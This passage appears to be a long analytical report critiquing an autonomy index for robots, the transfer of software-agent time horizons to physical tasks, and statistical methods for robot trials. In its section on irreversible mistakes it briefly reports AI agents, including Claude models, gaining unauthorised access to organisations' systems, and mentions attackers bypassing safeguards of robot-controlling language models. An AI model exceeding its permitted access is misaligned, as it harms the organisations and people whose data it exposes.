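which passes the embodiment gate for AAI-3. Now suppose that, instead of stopping, the robot brushes against the nurse's arm and leaves no injury. This is a minor incident with a weight of 1, so SS is $1 - 1 = 0$, E is zero and the whole index is zero.

The AAI-2 gate permits one minor incident per 100 hours, but a robot with exactly that record cannot reach the required E of 0.60. With AR and S2R at 0.90, reaching 0.60 requires an SS of about 0.27, which allows one minor incident every 136 hours and no near misses.

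The table gives the scores for several other records over 1,000 hours, again with AR and S2R at 0.90.

| Incidents in 1,000 hours | SS | E |
|---|---|---|
| 10 protective stops | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 20 protective stops | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 1 reportable injury | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 40 protective stops | 0 | 0 |
| 10 light contacts | 0 | 0 |
| 100 light contacts | 0 | 0 |

The formula counts 20 protective stops as equal to one reportable injury, and it gives 10 contacts the same score as 100. At four protective stops per 100 hours, SS is already zero. A robot in a busy corridor could easily stop four times in a morning, and each stop may be what its designers intended. Each stop also counts as a failed run, which lowers AR.

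A manufacturer could improve its score by letting the robot pass closer to people or push harder before it stops. The robot would stop and breach its margins less often because the margins would be looser, but people in the corridor would be at greater risk.

Evaluators may choose other weights, but no simple rescaling solves the problem. Dividing every weight by ten would give a reasonable SS of 0.90 for one light contact per 100 hours, but it would also give 0.50 for one reportable injury per 100 hours. Evaluators would do better to report protective stops separately, since their number depends on how crowded a place is as well as how the robot behaves.

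The success rate has the opposite problem, because the embodiment gates allow it to be low. If SS and S2R are both 1, a robot reaches the AAI-4 threshold of 0.90 with an AR of only 0.73, since $0.90^3 = 0.729$, so it could fail more than a quarter of its runs. Under the same assumptions, the minimum AR is 0.42 for AAI-3 and 0.22 for AAI-2.

Warehouse customers seem to expect far higher reliability than AAI-4 requires. Kacper Nowicki, chief executive of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, told Fortune (2026) that 99.9% reliability is "the cost of being allowed in the building". He has a product to sell, and Nomagic relies on conventional software around its AI model to catch errors. Still, a robot that met his standard would fail once in 1,000 runs, while one that just reached the AAI-4 threshold could fail up to 271 times. A separate minimum for AR would close this gap.

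### How much a weak axis lowers the index

Chojecki calls the index "non-compensatory", meaning that strength on one axis cannot make up for weakness on another. With a geometric mean, this is strictly true only when a score is zero. When all scores are above zero, a higher score on one axis can make up for a lower score on another, at a rate that depends on their weights.

In the robotics annex, embodiment has 1.25 of the 10.95 units of weight. Halving E therefore multiplies the index by

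$$0.5^{\,1.25/10.95} \approx 0.92$$

which is a drop of about 8%. If all ten axes stand at 0.80 and E falls to 0.40, the index falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Raising the other nine axes from 0.80 to about 0.875 brings it back to 0.80. A better memory and cheaper operation can thus hide the fact that the robot drops things or hits people.

The safety score (SS) counts for even less, because it is one of three equal parts of embodiment (E). Halving SS alone lowers the index by under 3%. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, more than all of embodiment, so an engineer who wants to raise the index quickly might prefer to let the robot rewrite its own software.

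The paper also includes an optional correction for "jaggedness", which multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest axis score to the median. In the example with E at 0.40 and the rest at 0.80, the corrected index is about 0.52, which is a much clearer warning. But the correction treats a low score the same way on every axis, so a reader who sees 0.52 cannot tell whether the robot is dangerous or just has a poor memory.

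Only the gates protect against an unsafe robot, because a high score elsewhere cannot make up for failing the incident conditions. This is a good reason to publish the gate results and leave out the index.

### The missing anchors

The gates for E apply to the calibrated score, which can't be calculated without the two anchors $L$ and $U$. Evaluators are supposed to publish both and keep them fixed for a period, but the paper gives no values for robots.

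The same robot with the same test record can pass different gates depending on the anchors $L$ and $U$. The linen robot with one near miss had a raw score of about 0.85. If $L$ is 0.20 and $U$ is 0.85, its calibrated score is almost 1, and it passes the embodiment gate for AAI-4. With anchors of 0.50 and 0.95, it scores 0.77 and passes only the gates for AAI-3 and AAI-2. With 0.70 and 1.00, it scores 0.49 and passes none of them.

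Until somebody publishes anchors, a threshold such as "E at least 0.60" doesn't describe any particular performance, so a claim that a robot "meets AAI-3" can't be interpreted. A buyer would do better to ask for the raw AR, SS and S2R, which Chojecki already wants evaluators to show.

### What the annex gets right

The annex is more useful as a list of things to measure than as a method for combining the measurements. It requires physical runs and calls for real-world success rates to be reported separately from the comparison with simulation. The accompanying rules for robot tests ban remote control and physical help during scored runs, so the operator's skill would not raise the remote-controlled humanoid's score.

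Recovery is also reported separately because, as Chojecki points out, a robot with a high success rate and a low recovery rate may depend on people who quietly reset it between runs. Throughput is reported separately because an overcautious robot, like the kitchen robot that keeps halting, can pass the gates and still be useless in production. The annex also calls for the mean time between failures, the mean time to repair and confidence intervals, all of which most robot demonstrations omit.

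The conditions for the 14-day test are also well chosen, because loads, friction, lighting and firmware all change in ordinary use. A robot that works only on the day of its demonstration would probably fail.

The most useful idea for a deployment decision may be one from the main part of the paper. Chojecki admits that an index cannot answer the question "how much can we safely delegate at a given quality bar without humans?" He proposes a curve called the delegability frontier. An evaluator sets an average allowance of human interventions, finds the best quality the system can reach within it, and then repeats this with smaller allowances. If $a$ is the autonomy demanded, from 0 to 1, the allowance is

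$$H_{\max}(a) = (1 - a)\,h_{\max}$$

Suppose the largest allowance, $h_{\max}$, is ten interventions per robot per night. At $a = 0.8$, the allowance is two. A hospital with one remote operator and five robots could read the quality at $a = 0.8$ from the curve and plan for about ten interventions a night across all five. The curve shows autonomy and quality separately but leaves out injuries, so the hospital would also need injury figures.

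### Since November 2025

Chojecki has developed the theory behind the scale but not the annex. *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025), which followed the original paper by a week, sets out general axioms for scores of this kind and proves that the AAI index satisfies them. The proof concerns the mathematical form of the index and is not evidence that it measures robots well.

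*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, December 2025) restates the scale and changes its index to a list of scores, one for each family of abilities. Each score is the system's worst result on any set of tests for that family. Evaluators may still combine the scores into one number, but "the vector form is primary". Listing the scores separately answers much of the objection about compensation, because a weak score stays visible.

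The restatement also changes what the levels mean. In the paper from a few weeks earlier, AAI-2 meant self-improving AI. It now means a broadly capable assistant with a short memory, and sustained self-improvement appears at AAI-4. An AAI level is therefore ambiguous unless the citation names the paper. The new version has no embodiment score, no robot gates and no data.

Two other papers by Chojecki from the same month use the same framework for software. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) defines the solution to a task as a string of text, and *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the theory to those two subjects.

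The scale has received little attention from others so far. Shimabukuro (2026) describes it in an overview written with ChatGPT's help, but doesn't test or criticise it. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (April 2026), a paper on how to classify robots and AI agents for regulation, still called for a general scale of computational autonomy modelled on the driving levels. Nobody appears to have published an AAI score for a real robot.

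Several newer proposals have moved away from a single index. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores software on seven dimensions, once while it works on a user's task and once while it is idle. The scale averages each set of scores but never combines the two averages, and it treats the full profile as the meaningful result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades the autonomy of AI systems in research by how much people intervene, and requires capability, reliability and risk to be reported separately.

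*AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends 18 figures for each benchmark, including rates of recovery, rule violations and human intervention. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews the evidence on robots' reliability, speed, cost and adaptability, task by task, in industrial, household and navigation work. These four measures are close to those requested of evaluators in the annex, but they do not include safety.

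## Whether a digital agent's score carries over to a robot

Robots have almost no published autonomy scores, but software agents have plenty, so a robot maker may want to borrow one. The argument would run like this:

1. A model can work alone on software tasks that take a person hours.
2. The same model, or one like it, can direct a robot.
3. A model that needs little help with software will need little help with a robot.
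4. The robot therefore deserves a similar autonomy level.

A sales pitch would probably leave out the third step, although the conclusion depends on it.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known evidence on long software tasks comes from METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models. Its regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

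An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is no longer the newest model, has a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR added it in May 2026 and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for horizons at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and METR says it is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a robot could work a 16-hour shift.

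Some models can work alone for a long time. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. So the first step of the argument is sound for some work, especially where a computer can check the result. It is weaker for less structured, "messier" tasks, where METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports much lower performance.

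Success half the time would also be a poor record for a robot. In the 2025 paper, the horizon for 80% success was roughly a fifth as long. METR's curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fivefold gap implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. If that still holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. For 99.9%, the figure Nomagic's chief executive gave for warehouses, the limit would be about 19 seconds. These are rough extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

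### Human time and physical work

How long a physical task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a robot. Picking up a plate takes a person a second or two, while carrying a meal across town may take twenty minutes. Rivière and Denain report that robots already deliver food commercially in several cities but do not do most household tasks commercially. People grasp things quickly because they have good hands and years of practice, which robots lack.

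Even on a computer, the time a task takes people can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for an AI. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay, reported that people needed a median of about 112 seconds for simple jobs in ordinary desktop programs and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best systems scored a little over 40%. The best models of that period could manage software tasks that take people roughly an hour, so a two-minute job with a mouse was harder for them than an hour of programming. Models have improved since.

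In 2025, METR compared horizons across several fields and found that some were more than a hundred times longer than others. All grew roughly exponentially, but at different rates. The horizon for mathematics contests grew about fiftyfold in a year, while the one for Tesla's driving software grew about sixfold in three years. Because Tesla's software is a specialised system, this comparison of progress in two fields doesn't test whether one model's skill carries over. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A rising software horizon gives some reason to expect progress in robotics, but nobody can use it to work out how well a robot carries linen today.

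Repetition causes another problem, because METR's rules count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, 40 ten-minute linen trips in a night count as a ten-minute task done 40 times. The robot would have to succeed on 98.3% of trips to have an even chance of a night without a failure, assuming failures are independent.

### Planning for a robot

The claim that a model "can direct a robot" may mean that it can plan the robot's actions, help build the robot's controller, or control the robot reliably. A model may be able to do one of these but not another.

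Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, examined planning in *Butter-Bench* (2025). The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine without an arm. The language model could send it commands to drive a certain distance, turn, take a photo or go to a point on a map, and could exchange messages with people. Other software turned these commands into motion.

Andon Labs tested how well language models could control a robot to deliver butter in a household on request, a job it split into five subtasks. The six models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DIGITIMES. *LLM robots can't pass butter* reports that, for comparison, people at a computer steered the same robot with the same commands. The best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. Since both used the same robot, its motors and sensors can't explain the difference.

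Those models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's results on simulated household tasks suggest that current ones may plan much better. But long missions are still difficult. *MissionBench* gives models a single instruction for a simulated drone mission, such as a patrol or an inspection, and lets them decide where to fly and what to report. All 22 models succeeded on fewer than 35% of the missions.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well but often broke the required command format or failed to end the task. A linen robot with the second fault could reach the right room but never register that it had finished.

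### Building the controller

Models are better at writing software for robots. In August 2025, Anthropic recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, and randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four to work without it. Each team had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude did more and worked faster, but Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

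Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming work without a human team. The work included connecting to the dog's camera and writing a program to detect the ball. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Anthropic makes the model and ran the test, but the gap is too large for generous timing to explain.

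A researcher still had to approve Claude's commands and each move to the next task. This arrangement is at most Level 4 (the user as approver) on Feng and colleagues' scale, so the speed record doesn't show that Claude could have worked unsupervised.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Digital to Physical*, had language models train robot policies. Their system, RoboCoach, writes the training code, runs it and reads the errors and learning curves. A second model describes in words what happens in videos of the robot's attempts, such as a jerky approach knocking an object aside. RoboCoach then revises the code or returns to an earlier version.

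Across 32 simulated tasks and seven models, the resulting policies succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 39% when the models had to write the code in one go. Policies from the human-written code supplied with the simulators succeeded 60% of the time, but some of that code was a weak baseline, including a peg-insertion policy that never succeeded.

Lei and colleagues then ran policies on physical arms in two laboratories. The counts below follow from their reported success rates.

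| Task | Runs of each policy | Successes, human-engineered | Successes, RoboCoach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Stack cubes | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Put a container on a plate | 18 | 11 | 15 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 18 | 15 | 18 |

RoboCoach's policies did better than the comparison policies on every task, succeeding in 42 of 56 runs against 32. With so few runs, some of the differences could be due to chance. The banana policy succeeded in 77% of simulated attempts but only 40% of real ones.

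The experiment is good evidence that a digital agent can improve a robot, but poor evidence for giving the robot the agent's autonomy level. RoboCoach has no direct access to the robot's sensors or motors, and the finished policy controls the arm without it. A score for RoboCoach would therefore describe how independently it does an engineer's work. A policy that stacks cubes half the time still needs someone nearby to handle the failures, even if RoboCoach developed it without help.

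Even the digital score depends on the software used with the model, as well as the model itself. GPT-5.2's average success rate on one group of simulated tasks was 59% with RoboCoach, but 10% with OpenClaw and 8% with Hermes, which are both general-purpose agent frameworks. A robot maker who uses the same model with different software can't assume the same result.

### Controlling it reliably

Opus 4.7 programmed the robot dog in minutes but never got it to fetch the ball. Ilie and colleagues report that it moved the dog behind the ball and lined it up, but then knocked the ball with too little control. The human teams' programs also failed at this, but people using a hand controller could nudge the ball back by correcting the dog as the ball drifted. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, which showed that the hardware was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues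 think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software.

Having the model steer directly would bring back the delays of the Galbot test, in which the simulation paused for every call to GPT-6 Astra. Outside a simulation, a rolling ball would keep moving during each call.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a similar gap between doing parts of a job well and completing the whole job. Andon Labs asked 15 models to write software for a drone that finds and follows a person in an office. It split the job into building a map, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. Andon Labs's own baseline programs, written with the help of coding agents, completed the whole job.

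Claude Fable 5 did best. In at least one of ten simulations, it matched or beat the baseline on every part except building the map. On a real drone, it was better than the baseline at detecting and following a person. But errors in its map caused errors in locating and flying the drone, so the drone flew into a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

Averaged over the ten simulations, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five parts. Anthropic estimates that models can do a task consistently about six months after they can first do it once, so reliable control may be possible soon despite the 2026 results. But a hospital has to approve a robot based on how it performs now, and patients will encounter its average performance more often than its best.

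The third step of the argument is therefore the weak one. The model could program the robot dog without a team, but it would have needed a person to fetch the ball.

### Mistakes that can be undone

Software agents can often afford to fail. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, and a test that checks only the finished program ignores the failed attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that the agent gets up to three. It will complete

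$$1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%$$

of its tasks, with about 42 failed attempts for every 100 tasks. In software, those are discarded drafts. A robot that carried glasses with the same success rate, and had spares to try again, would complete 97 deliveries out of 100 and break about 42 glasses.

Digital agents can also test their work in advance. In one run of the drone test, Fable 5 built its own rough copy of the simulated environment and tried out its code there before submitting it. A robot's developers can also use a simulator, but the banana policy shows how far simulated results may be from the robot's actual performance.

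Digital harm can also be permanent. In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems on several occasions, four of which involved Claude models, according to Anthropic. An administrator can restore altered files from a backup, but cannot undo an intruder's viewing of a patient's records. A digital error can also affect thousands of computers within minutes, while a collision injures only people within the robot's reach.

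Many robot mistakes are easy to fix. If the linen robot leaves a bag on the wrong ward, someone can fetch it in ten minutes. How much a mistake matters depends on whether anyone can restore what the particular action changed, how much effort or money that would take, and how long they have to notice. Physical contact usually leaves the least time. A reviewer can hold back a software update for a day, but a moving arm can injure someone on contact. Stopping it afterwards doesn't heal the injury and may be unsafe.

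A digital attack can also cause physical harm. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can bypass the safeguards of language models that control robots, which could let them deliberately cause a collision.

Zheng and colleagues' advice to lower an agent's autonomy where its actions are hard to undo therefore works better when applied to each action than to the robot as a whole. On the ward, a language model could choose the order of the deliveries, where a mistake would cause a delay of a few minutes. Separate software with its own tests would limit how fast the arm moves near a patient.

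## Measuring task success on real robots and in simulation

The strict success rate is easy to calculate, but it depends on how the evaluator sets up each run, who judges it and how many runs there are.

### What happens in a trial

A trial is one attempt at a task from a chosen starting state. An operator moves the robot to its starting pose, lays out the objects, gives the instruction and watches. Somebody then judges the result, and the operator puts everything back for the next trial.

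Engineers can start every software test from exactly the same state by restoring a saved copy of the files, but they can't put physical objects back on a table as precisely. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots for particular tasks, points out that small differences in object placement, lighting or wear can change a task's difficulty considerably. Its evaluators reuse a fixed set of layouts for each task, such as ten for inserting a cup. This makes comparisons fairer, but a cup at a real site could be in many other positions.

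The person who lays out the objects can change the score. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a service that gives researchers remote access to ten robots. They have seen the measured success rate swing from 0% to 100% and back with the same model, task and props. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Testers who had developed the models got better results because they found a "sweet spot" where the robot tended to succeed, and favoured it while appearing to place the object at random. People who had only read the instructions got unstable results, partly because they didn't know how much the objects should vary. The service now superimposes a reference photo on the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

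Test objects also wear out. During the tests for *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compares policies on a set of low-cost arms, an eye-drops carton and some velcro deteriorated, so later trials may have differed in difficulty from earlier ones. Operators in these tests decided for themselves when to end a trial, so a robot that needed 50 seconds would fail if its operator stopped the trial after 40.

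Evaluators need to decide how to score interrupted trials before testing begins. *Rho* (2026) counts a trial as a failure if the policy's behaviour forces the operator to stop it. If an unrelated camera or hardware fault spoils the trial before the policy has properly started, the operator resets the scene and repeats it. Repeating those trials is reasonable when comparing policies, but a deployment case should count them as failures, because a hospital robot whose camera fails doesn't deliver the linen.

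The definition of success varies even more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a criterion for success, but no two used the same one. One required the hand to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. Only 70 papers gave the number of trials behind a reported rate. For the linen robot, "delivered" could mean the bag is on the right shelf or just somewhere in the storeroom, and these definitions might give very different success rates.

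### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. Its measured rate is 90%, but a robot with a true rate of 85% or 95% could easily produce the same record. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Across many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The measured rate is 90% in every row below.

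| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Quadrupling the number of trials roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. Even a perfect record leaves a lot of doubt when there are few trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which lists the interval for every possible result of ten trials, gives a lower limit of 72% for ten successes out of ten. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a slightly different method and gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 out of 20.

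Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, an evaluator needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Many robot papers report 10 or 20 trials.

Very high reliability is the most expensive to show. A robot with a true success rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $p^n$. To claim at least 99.9% success with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs enough clean trials that a robot at exactly 99.9% would produce such a record at most 5% of the time:

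$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), simple tabletop trials took about a minute each, including the reset. At that pace, 2,995 trials would take about 50 hours. At 40 trips a night, the linen robot would need 75 nights without a failure to complete that many. If it failed once, the evaluator would need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim.

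A robot with a true success rate of 99.95% fails half as often as the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The evaluator should therefore plan for some failures and decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to permit.

### Why trials on one robot are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. If a camera slips slightly on Tuesday morning, it may affect every trial that day. *Physical AI* lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons trials may be correlated.

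A standard correction for clustered data gives a rough idea of the effect. If an evaluator runs $n$ trials in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same group, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the 50 trials were run ten on each of five days, and outcomes within each day had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as 18 independent trials. The interval for a 90% success rate would then widen from 79–96% to about 68–97%.

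The correction works only if the evaluator has several groups to compare. No number of trials with one robot at one site can show how much robots or sites differ. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, notes that even robots of the same model can vary in hardware and calibration. Its evaluators tested each policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials per task on each robot. Testing two robots gives a better estimate of how the rest of a fleet will perform than testing one, but two is still a small sample.

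A hospital chain should therefore run 50 trials on each of ten robots at different sites rather than 500 on one robot. If it wants to approve only one robot on one ward, it can spread the trials across different weeks, shifts and operators.

### Large comparisons on real robots

Most rigorous studies compare policies with one another, which is easier than estimating how well one policy will perform in use. The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) ran 1,800 trials on real robots for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a robot policy trained on many tasks at once. TRI trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and tested whether this had advantages over training a separate policy from scratch for each task.

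For each starting layout, evaluators ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which one was running, before moving to the next layout. Changes in lighting or wear therefore affected all the policies about equally. Evaluators ran each policy 50 times per task and condition when testing on real robots, and usually 200 times when testing in simulation.

After further training on the individual task, the large model did better overall than the single-task policy. Among tasks it had already seen in training, it had a statistically clear advantage on two of three real tasks under normal conditions, and on two of five when TRI changed the conditions. On a new task, laying a breakfast table, a large model further trained on 15% of the task's data beat the single-task policy trained on all of it.

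The absolute success rates are much less informative. TRI made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success, because differences between policies are easiest to see near that rate. A robot that succeeded half the time in this study might do better or worse in a particular kitchen, where the job could be easier or harder.

The TRI team also had a separate group check the judging of about 27% of its nearly 2,700 real trials, which found a 2.31% discrepancy in the success results. A discrepancy of that size hardly matters when comparing policies with success rates near 50%, but it is more than 20 times the failure rate of a robot that is 99.9% reliable. Showing that a robot is that reliable requires a way of judging success that is more reliable than the robot, such as a barcode scan at the shelf.

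*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared robot policies at seven universities to get more variety than one laboratory could provide. Evaluators used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. In each session, an evaluator ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were, and said which did better. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies.

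Ranking methods turn these preferences into a score $\theta$ for each policy. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Atreya and colleagues added terms for each task's difficulty, because two policies can look equally good on a task that is trivial for both. To check the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 trials in all. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the ranking from these trials than that of a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, since the trials used the same tasks, but it suggests that a few fixed scenes are a poor test of a general-purpose robot.

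A ranking still does not show whether the best policy is good enough for a hospital. All seven policies might be adequate for an easy job and useless for a hard one. Atreya and colleagues also admit that the design makes it difficult to vary one condition at a time, so it would not show how much a dimmer corridor affects performance.

### When evaluators may stop early

Trials on real robots are slow, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the result looks clear. With an ordinary statistical test, stopping this way produces too many false positives. If an evaluator compares two equally good policies, checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first "significant" difference, the false-positive rate rises from the nominal 5% to about 19%.

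Sequential tests let evaluators check results after each trial without inflating the false-positive rate. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator first chooses the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator uses a decision rule to determine whether to continue or stop. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applied sequential methods to Toyota Research Institute's results and reports needing up to 50% fewer trials on hardware and 70% fewer in simulation.

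The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as policies are added. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so splitting a 5% error allowance equally leaves about 0.24% for each comparison, which then needs more trials. *AnyRank* (2026) redistributes the allowance among comparisons as results come in, so the evaluator can stop early while controlling the overall risk of error.

The same discipline should apply to a vendor's acceptance test. A vendor who runs trials until the last 100 look good, and reports only those, can make the robot's success rate look higher than it is.

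### Randomised and paired simulation

Simulated trials can all start from the same state, cost little and damage no hardware. But it is hard to know whether their results hold for the physical robot.

In domain randomisation, a common technique, the software starts each simulated trial by drawing properties such as friction, weight, lighting and camera position at random from ranges set by an engineer. A policy that succeeds across these ranges is less likely to depend on one exact value. But the ranges cover only what the engineer thought of, and their width affects the score. If they include floors much more slippery than the hospital's, the simulated success rate may be too low.

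Paired trials show how far the simulator can be trusted. The evaluator recreates the starting state of each real trial in simulation, runs the same policy in both and compares the results one by one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small set of such pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated trials. In its basic form, the method estimates the real success rate as

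$$\hat{p}_{\text{real}} = \bar{f}_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

where $\bar{f}_N$ is the average result of $N$ additional simulated trials, and $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the real and simulated results of pair $i$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 pairs of matched simulated and real trials, it succeeds 46 times in simulation and 41 times in reality, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 80%. If every real success was also a simulated success, the standard error is about 4.3 points, compared with 5.4 for the 50 real trials alone. The gain is useful but modest because the correction still depends on 50 real trials. If simulated and real results disagree more often, the gain shrinks or disappears.

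### Correlation between simulated and real results

Most studies instead test whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. They usually report Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Many also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all policies. An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator ranked all the policies in the correct order.

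Simulated and real results are often very highly correlated. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated picking results with 752 real picking tasks from RoboArena and found a correlation of $r = 0.96$. For opening and closing tasks, which had fewer real trials, the correlations were positive but less certain.

Some newer simulators learn from video instead of using programmed physics. Given a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements, they generate what its cameras would show. Nobody has to build a digital model of each object, which is especially hard for cloth and other soft things. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, 2025) compared such a simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated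 their success rates. The generated trials lasted only eight seconds, so they don't show whether the simulator would stay accurate through a ten-minute delivery.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) also use a model to judge the generated videos and report an $r$ of 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 90 sessions each. Its simulator received the opening image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the test shows that the simulator can predict the results of given actions, but it doesn't show how a policy would react to the generated images.

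Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated and still differ. If three policies score 30%, 50% and 70% in simulation and 50%, 70% and 90% in reality, $r$ is 1, but every prediction is 20 points too low. *DREAM* (2026) found a similar pattern with three policies on two tasks. Its correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 and its MMRV was 0, but simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success.

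Three policies are also a very small sample. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three points would still give an $r$ above 0.98 or below −0.98 about one time in eight. *H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so it pools 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling makes the correlation steadier, but the result also reflects differences between tasks. If some tasks are easy both in simulation and on real robots, and others are hard in both, the correlation can be high even when simulated scores do not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

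### Why S2R is a poor measure of agreement

Unlike a correlation, the AAI scale's S2R (one minus the gap between the simulated and real success rates) falls when every prediction is 20 points too low. But a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time in both places still scores a perfect 1. This matters less if a reader sees the success rate next to it. A worse problem is that errors on different tasks can cancel out. Suppose the linen robot does two jobs, with the same number of trials of each:

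| Task | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bag | 100% | 60% |
| Open a door | 60% | 100% |
| Both together | 80% | 80% |

S2R is 1 even though the simulator is off by 40 percentage points on each task. Averaging the absolute differences across tasks would instead give an agreement of 0.60.

Errors can cancel within a single task too. If the robot succeeds on one half of the layouts in simulation and on the other half in reality, both rates are 50% and S2R is 1, but the results disagree on every layout. Chojecki calls for paired trials, but the formula uses only the two averages. Reporting the share of pairs that disagree would reveal these disagreements.

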